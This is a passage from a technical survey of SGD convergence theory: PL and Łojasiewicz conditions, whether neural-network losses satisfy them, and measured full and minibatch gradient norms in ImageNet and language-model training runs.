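|E φ(x_t) − π(φ)| ≤ κρ^t(1 + ‖x_1‖²),

where π(φ) is the mean of φ under π, and κ and ρ < 1 depend on η.

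Taking φ(x) = ‖∇f(x)‖ shows that the expected gradient norm at the last iterate has a limit. If f is also L-smooth and the noise has bounded variance, the classical bound on the average implies that this limit is at most σ√(Lη). So dissipative functions have a last-iterate guarantee from any starting point, even with several minima. However, κ and ρ are not explicit, and ρ may be extremely close to 1 because moving between basins can take time exponential in 1/η.

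To show that the iterates end up near a minimum, Yu and colleagues add conditions that make every stationary point a global minimum. One version requires the PL inequality outside a ball and only a weaker inequality inside it. This also offers a way around Węgrzyn's lemma. For example, let f(x) = x⁴ for |x| ≤ 1 and 6x² − 8|x| + 3 beyond. This function is 12-smooth, and its squared derivative is at least 16 times the smaller of the gap f(x) − min f and the gap to the power 3/2. With a constant step size η, the expected gap settles at order η^(2/3), rather than the order η obtained under the PL condition.

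| Assumption on f | Conclusion for the last iterate | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| PL condition and L-smoothness | Squared gradient of order 1/T with steps of order 1/t | Global |
| Łojasiewicz inequality with β > 1/2, run confined to a compact set | Gap close to order t^(−1/(4β−1)) | Global within the set |
| Łojasiewicz inequality at every stationary point | Iterates converge to a stationary point or tend to infinity, with no rate | Global |
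| Łojasiewicz inequality near a minimum | Gap close to order t^(−1/(4β−1)), if the run stays nearby | Local |
| Positive definite Hessian at a minimum | Squared distance of order 1/t^p with steps of order 1/t^p, if the run stays nearby | Local |
| Dissipativity, constant step size | Distribution converges geometrically, at an unknown speed | Global |

### Do neural networks satisfy such conditions?

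The global PL condition fails for typical deep networks because their losses have suboptimal stationary points, as Karimi and colleagues point out. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and is trained to map 1 to 1 with the loss f(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, but the loss is 1/2 and the minimum is 0.

Away from the origin, the same network behaves well:

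‖∇f(a, b)‖² = (ab − 1)²(a² + b²) = 2(a² + b²) f(a, b).

The PL inequality therefore holds with constant μ wherever a² + b² ≥ μ. This extends to larger networks with squared loss on n examples. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the weights. If the network can fit the data exactly, the inequality holds wherever the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least μ. That eigenvalue can be positive only if there are at least as many weights as outputs, so overparameterised networks are the natural candidates for satisfying this condition.

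Weissmann and colleagues cite a proof that overparameterised networks satisfy a local version of the PL condition. They also cite two convergence results for SGD. One requires a sufficiently small initial loss, and the other requires SGD to start inside a region where the condition holds. Lei and colleagues list one-hidden-layer networks, residual networks with linear activations and matrix factorisation as examples of PL functions. Such claims must also be restricted to a region, because the two-weight network, the simplest case of matrix factorisation, violates the condition at the origin.

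Recent papers use a more general argument. Weissmann and colleagues (revised 2025) and Węgrzyn (2026) both cite a theorem of Dereich and Kassing that networks with analytic activation functions have analytic losses, which implies that a Łojasiewicz inequality holds in a neighbourhood of every stationary point. But analyticity alone gives no information about the size of the neighbourhood or the constant c, and β may be close to 1. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU networks. The spam filter's loss is analytic too, so the theorem is weak evidence about a run of practical length.

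The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can also fail for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If a model can separate the classes perfectly, the loss approaches zero only as the weights tend to infinity. In the one-parameter case ln(1 + e^−x), the gap and the size of the slope are both close to e^−x for large x. The squared slope is therefore far smaller than the gap, and no μ > 0 satisfies the condition. The Łojasiewicz inequality with β = 1 does hold on the half-line x ≥ 0.

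The noise in overparameterised training may make up for some of this. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) calls a global Łojasiewicz inequality restrictive and studies noise that shrinks with the loss. It proves almost sure convergence to the global minimum for some nonconvex functions that do not satisfy such an inequality.

### How wide the class can be

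For exact gradients, we can identify the functions that have a last-iterate guarantee holding uniformly over all starting points where f is below a given value. Suppose f is L-smooth, has as many derivatives as variables, and tends to infinity in every direction, and let η < 1/L.

If every stationary point is a global minimum, the guarantee exists. Between any two function values above the minimum, the gradient norm has a positive lower bound, so gradient descent gets from the higher value to the lower one in a bounded number of steps.

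Now suppose some stationary point a is not a global minimum, and let b be a global minimum. By Sard's theorem, f is constant on each connected piece of the set of stationary points, so a and b belong to different pieces. As in Drori and Shamir's proof, x_T traces a continuous path from a to b as the starting point moves along the segment between them. The path must cross the space between the pieces, where the gradient norm is at least a positive constant independent of T. So for every T, some starting point on the segment gives a final gradient norm at least that large.

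A guarantee for all noise of variance at most σ² includes the noiseless case, so it also holds only if every stationary point is a global minimum. It is not known whether this condition is sufficient with noise, particularly if f flattens out far away. *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) proves almost sure convergence under a condition slightly weaker than a Łojasiewicz-type inequality, but gives rates only under the PL condition. If the noise has some minimum variance in every direction, a guarantee can also hold for functions with several minima, as the dissipative case shows, but no general rate with explicit constants is known for them.

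The best rate is also unclear within the Łojasiewicz family. On a bounded region, every convex function with a minimiser there satisfies the inequality with β = 1, because the gap is at most ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x − x*‖. The recursion then gives a rate of t^(−1/3), while proofs that use convexity reach 1/√T. Weissmann and colleagues note that the slower rate is exact when the recursion holds with equality, but this doesn't show that SGD is that slow on any function with β = 1.

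## Gradient norms measured when training neural networks

The theorems so far describe how small gradients must become. In large neural networks, the gradient often stays well above zero even after the loss has stopped falling. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found this in both an image classifier and a language model. (They first posted the paper as *On Convergence of Training Loss Without Reaching Stationary Points*.)

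### Full gradients and minibatch gradients

Stationarity concerns the full gradient ∇f(x_t), but training logs usually record the norm of the minibatch gradient g_t, which averages the gradients of the B examples in one step. If V is the variance of a single example's gradient, then

E‖g_t‖² = ‖∇f(x_t)‖² + V/B.

The logged norm is therefore positive even at a stationary point. For example, the logged norm is 0.286 at the minimum of the spam filter's loss when each step draws one email.

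A very large sample makes the noise term negligible. Alternatively, one can compare two batch sizes b < B and cancel it:

‖∇f‖² ≈ (B‖g_B‖² − b‖g_b‖²)/(B − b).

In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) get both norms without extra computation when many processors share a batch. Each processor computes a small-batch gradient, and the average of these gradients is the large-batch gradient. A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) averages estimates over 4,096 batches for language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

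### ImageNet and Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues estimated the full gradient of a ResNet101 image classifier, trained on ImageNet, from 160,000 images. For a four-layer Transformer-XL language model trained on WT103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they used 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To check that the samples were large enough, they computed the ImageNet estimate on samples of increasing size. It fell from 2.68 on several hundred images to 0.76, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 on the four largest samples. These numbers fit the formula above, and subtracting the remaining noise leaves about 0.69, so sampling error does not explain the nonzero gradient. On the smallest sample, however, noise accounts for 93% of the squared norm, so norms logged from batches of that size would be poor estimates of the full gradient norm.

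The standard ImageNet schedule starts with a step size of 0.1 and divides it by 10 every 30 epochs. The loss levelled off within each period, but the full-gradient norm stayed roughly unchanged, between about 0.2 and 0.6 in the plots. The noise grew during the run.

Constant step sizes did not remove the gradient either. The ranges below are approximate readings from the plots of 90-epoch runs.

| Step size | Full-gradient norm | Noise norm |
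|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4–0.5 | 3.2–4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6–1.2 | 8–10 |
| 0.001 | 0.5–2 | 12–16 |

(The noise figures probably describe small batches, although the paper defines them for single images. Single-image noise of about 9 could not raise the estimate from 0.70 to 2.68 on several hundred images.)

Smaller steps led to larger gradients, the opposite of what the classical noise floor predicts if L and σ² stay fixed. Extending the run with step size 0.01 to 300 epochs did not make the gradient vanish. It also did not vanish for Transformer-XL, with either constant steps or cosine decay.

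These endings look different from Drori and Shamir's worst case, in which a run has tiny gradients for a long time and then stops where the gradient is large. In the ImageNet runs the gradient is substantial throughout, so stopping a few epochs earlier would not give a small gradient.

On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset, the full gradient did fall to zero. The network fitted its training data almost perfectly, and when f is smooth, the gradient must be small wherever the loss is close to its infimum.

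### How the loss can settle while the gradient does not

Zhang and colleagues propose that the distribution of the weights stabilizes while the weights keep changing. Once the distribution is invariant, the expected loss stays the same from step to step.

To see what this implies about the gradient, expand the loss to second order over one SGD step, writing H for the Hessian:

f(x_{t+1}) ≈ f(x_t) − η⟨∇f(x_t), g_t⟩ + (η²/2) g_tᵀHg_t.

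If the expected loss doesn't change, the last two terms must cancel on average. With κ for the average curvature along the steps, weighted by their squared length, this gives

E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≈ (ηκ/2) E‖g_t‖².

The factor 1/2 in this equation comes from integrating along the step. Zhang and colleagues give a heuristic version without it. On a quadratic, the equation with the factor gives exactly the noise floor from the section on step sizes.

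The curvature term must cancel nearly all of the first-order decrease in the loss. If plain SGD has η = 0.01 and a full-gradient norm of 0.6, each step lowers the loss by 0.0036 to first order. With batches of 256 images, an ImageNet epoch has about 5,000 steps, so the total reduction would be 18 per epoch, several times the entire loss.

Cutting the step size lowers the loss because multiplying η by c < 1 multiplies the equation's descent term by c but its curvature term by c². The next step then lowers the expected loss by about c(1 − c)ηE‖∇f(x_t)‖². Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large cut always lowers the expected loss at the next step if the network is twice continuously differentiable, the weights stay bounded and the gradient is not zero throughout the invariant distribution. Their theorem does not cover later steps.

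In their main theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average one-step change in the loss over the first n iterates is of order log(1/δ)/√n. As in the classical proof, the intermediate losses cancel when the changes are added, leaving the difference between the first and last loss, divided by n, plus an average of random errors. The argument works for any bounded loss, so the main task for neural networks is to show that the loss stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues do this for simple layered networks with weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at each step) and suitably small initial weights. A second version of the result covers batch normalisation, but neither version covers the convolutions and skip connections of ResNet101.

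The theorem does not show that the gradient stays away from zero, and the average loss need not have a limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a continuous map on a bounded set for which such averages never converge, although it does not come from gradient descent. They leave the behaviour of the last iterate open. This question matters because, in their plots, the average loss over an epoch follows a much smoother curve than the loss at the epoch's final weights.

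There may also be more than one invariant distribution. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that runs from different starting points can have different long-run averages, so it studies the network's learned function rather than its weights.

### Which classical assumptions fail

Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) emphasise in *Understanding the “Unstable Convergence” of Gradient Descent* that the descent lemma guarantees progress only if η < 2/L. Zhang and colleagues illustrate what can happen when this condition fails with f(u, v) = 100 sin u sin v, for which L = 100. Exact gradient descent converges with η = 0.01, but with η = 0.04 it ends up jumping among a few points where the gradient is not zero.

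Neural networks often train close to this limit. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that under exact gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it hovers around 2/η, which they called the edge of stability. For SGD, *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient hovers around 2/η instead. The largest curvature of the full loss stays lower, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. In both cases, the curvature during training depends on the step size, whereas the classical theory fixes L first and then chooses η.

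The assumption of bounded variance is also doubtful. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved randomly initialised language models in random directions and measured the gradient noise. Above a constant level, the variance grew like the distance from the starting point to the power a, with a = 0.98 for a model with 100 million parameters and 1.49 for one with a billion. They prove that with such noise and a ≤ 2, finding an ε-stationary point takes on the order of ε^−(4+a) stochastic gradients in the worst case, compared with ε⁻⁴ when the variance is bounded. The measurements cover a limited range of distances and do not follow a training run, so they cannot show that the variance keeps growing during training.

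### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Aach and colleagues recorded the full gradient and the noise separately in 433 training runs, including 178 with GPT-style language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained these models on 20 billion tokens with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. Their main measure is the gradient noise scale, V/‖∇f‖², which would grow without limit if the full gradient vanished while the noise remained. In well-tuned language-model runs, it ended between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. At that level, the full gradient still accounts for at least half of the minibatch gradient's squared norm when the batch has a million tokens.

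The noise scale rose during training, so the full gradient shrank relative to the noise. Multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 reduced the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. This agrees with the balance equation, in which a smaller ηκ means a smaller full gradient relative to the noise. However, the equation is for plain SGD, so the comparison with AdamW is only qualitative.

Other recent reports give only logged norms. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, also with AdamW and cosine decay to 10%. The median minibatch norm after warm-up was 0.128. Most of the run used batches of 4.7 million tokens, so the full-gradient norm would be about 0.12 if the noise scale were 1 million tokens, and about 0.07 if it were 10 million. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Portuguese language model whose logged norm stayed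 near 0.10 for most of training, apart from a few spikes. The model's validation loss was still falling at the end.

The logged gradient norm can rise or fall as the learning rate decays. In *SoFT* (2026), which adapts existing language models to new tasks, the average norm fell from 1.014 in the first tenth of the steps to 0.178 in the last tenth for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.770 to 0.555 for one with 1.5 billion. But in Defazio's *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), the norm more than doubled towards the end of a run that trained a model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens.

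Defazio traces the increase to weight decay combined with normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights x before such a layer by a constant does not change its output, so their gradient is perpendicular to x. For SGD with weight decay λ, this gives

‖x_{t+1}‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖x_t‖² + η²‖g_t‖².

For small ηλ, the shrinking of the weights by weight decay balances their growth from gradient steps when ‖g_t‖/‖x_t‖ = √(2λ/η), so cutting the learning rate η tenfold raises this ratio by a factor of 3.2. Defazio reduced the weight decay λ in proportion to the learning rate, which largely removed the increase in gradient norm and also lowered the loss. On ImageNet, the same correction removed the late jump, but the gradient norm still rose slowly throughout training.

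This does not show that the full gradient grew relative to the noise. Defazio notes that the logged norm in such runs depends mostly on noise and the scale of the weights. The batches had about 256,000 tokens, so if the noise scale was between 500,000 and 1 million tokens, noise made up two thirds to four fifths of the squared norm.

### Is stationarity the right criterion?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation theory needs another notion of convergence, because the loss can settle without the gradient becoming small. They suspect that the focus on stationary points also explains why variance reduction has had little practical use despite its faster worst-case rate. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) objects to this focus because a point can be stationary and still have a loss far above the minimum. It also cites Defazio's rising gradient norms, but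 these are weak evidence about stationarity because they were measured on minibatches.

Normalisation layers also allow part of the gradient to shrink without the network improving. Doubling the weights before such a layer halves their gradient but leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so, apart from the effect of weight decay, scaling up these weights can make their gradient as small as desired. Any threshold ε is also partly a matter of convention. For example, the ImageNet gradients at step size 0.1 would pass the threshold of 1 that Dutta and colleagues used for handwritten digits.

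With a fixed step size, the classical bound has a noise floor of Lησ², so it does not guarantee that the gradient vanishes. When η is close to 1/L, the floor is about σ², which allows the full gradient to be as large as the noise in g_t. The measured ImageNet gradients are much smaller. If L rises in proportion as η falls, smaller steps do not lower the floor.

The runs were also far too short to test the classical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' rough estimates of the largest curvature on ImageNet lie between about 1,000 and 3,000, and their sample-size measurements imply a noise variance of roughly 10 for batches of 256 images. With L = 1,000, Δ = 5 and σ² = 10, guaranteeing a typical gradient norm of ε = 0.1 takes 8LΔσ²/ε⁴ = 4 billion steps, or about 800,000 epochs, with a step size of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Their longest ImageNet run had 300 epochs, and the smallest constant step size they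 tried there was 0.001.

The measurements don't contradict the theorems, but a guarantee that requires 800,000 epochs cannot explain why 90 are enough to train a useful classifier. Stationarity is a more realistic target when a network can fit all its training data, as on CIFAR-10, because the noise can then vanish with the gradient. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, and many continuations of a sentence are plausible, so considerable gradient noise would remain even at a minimum.
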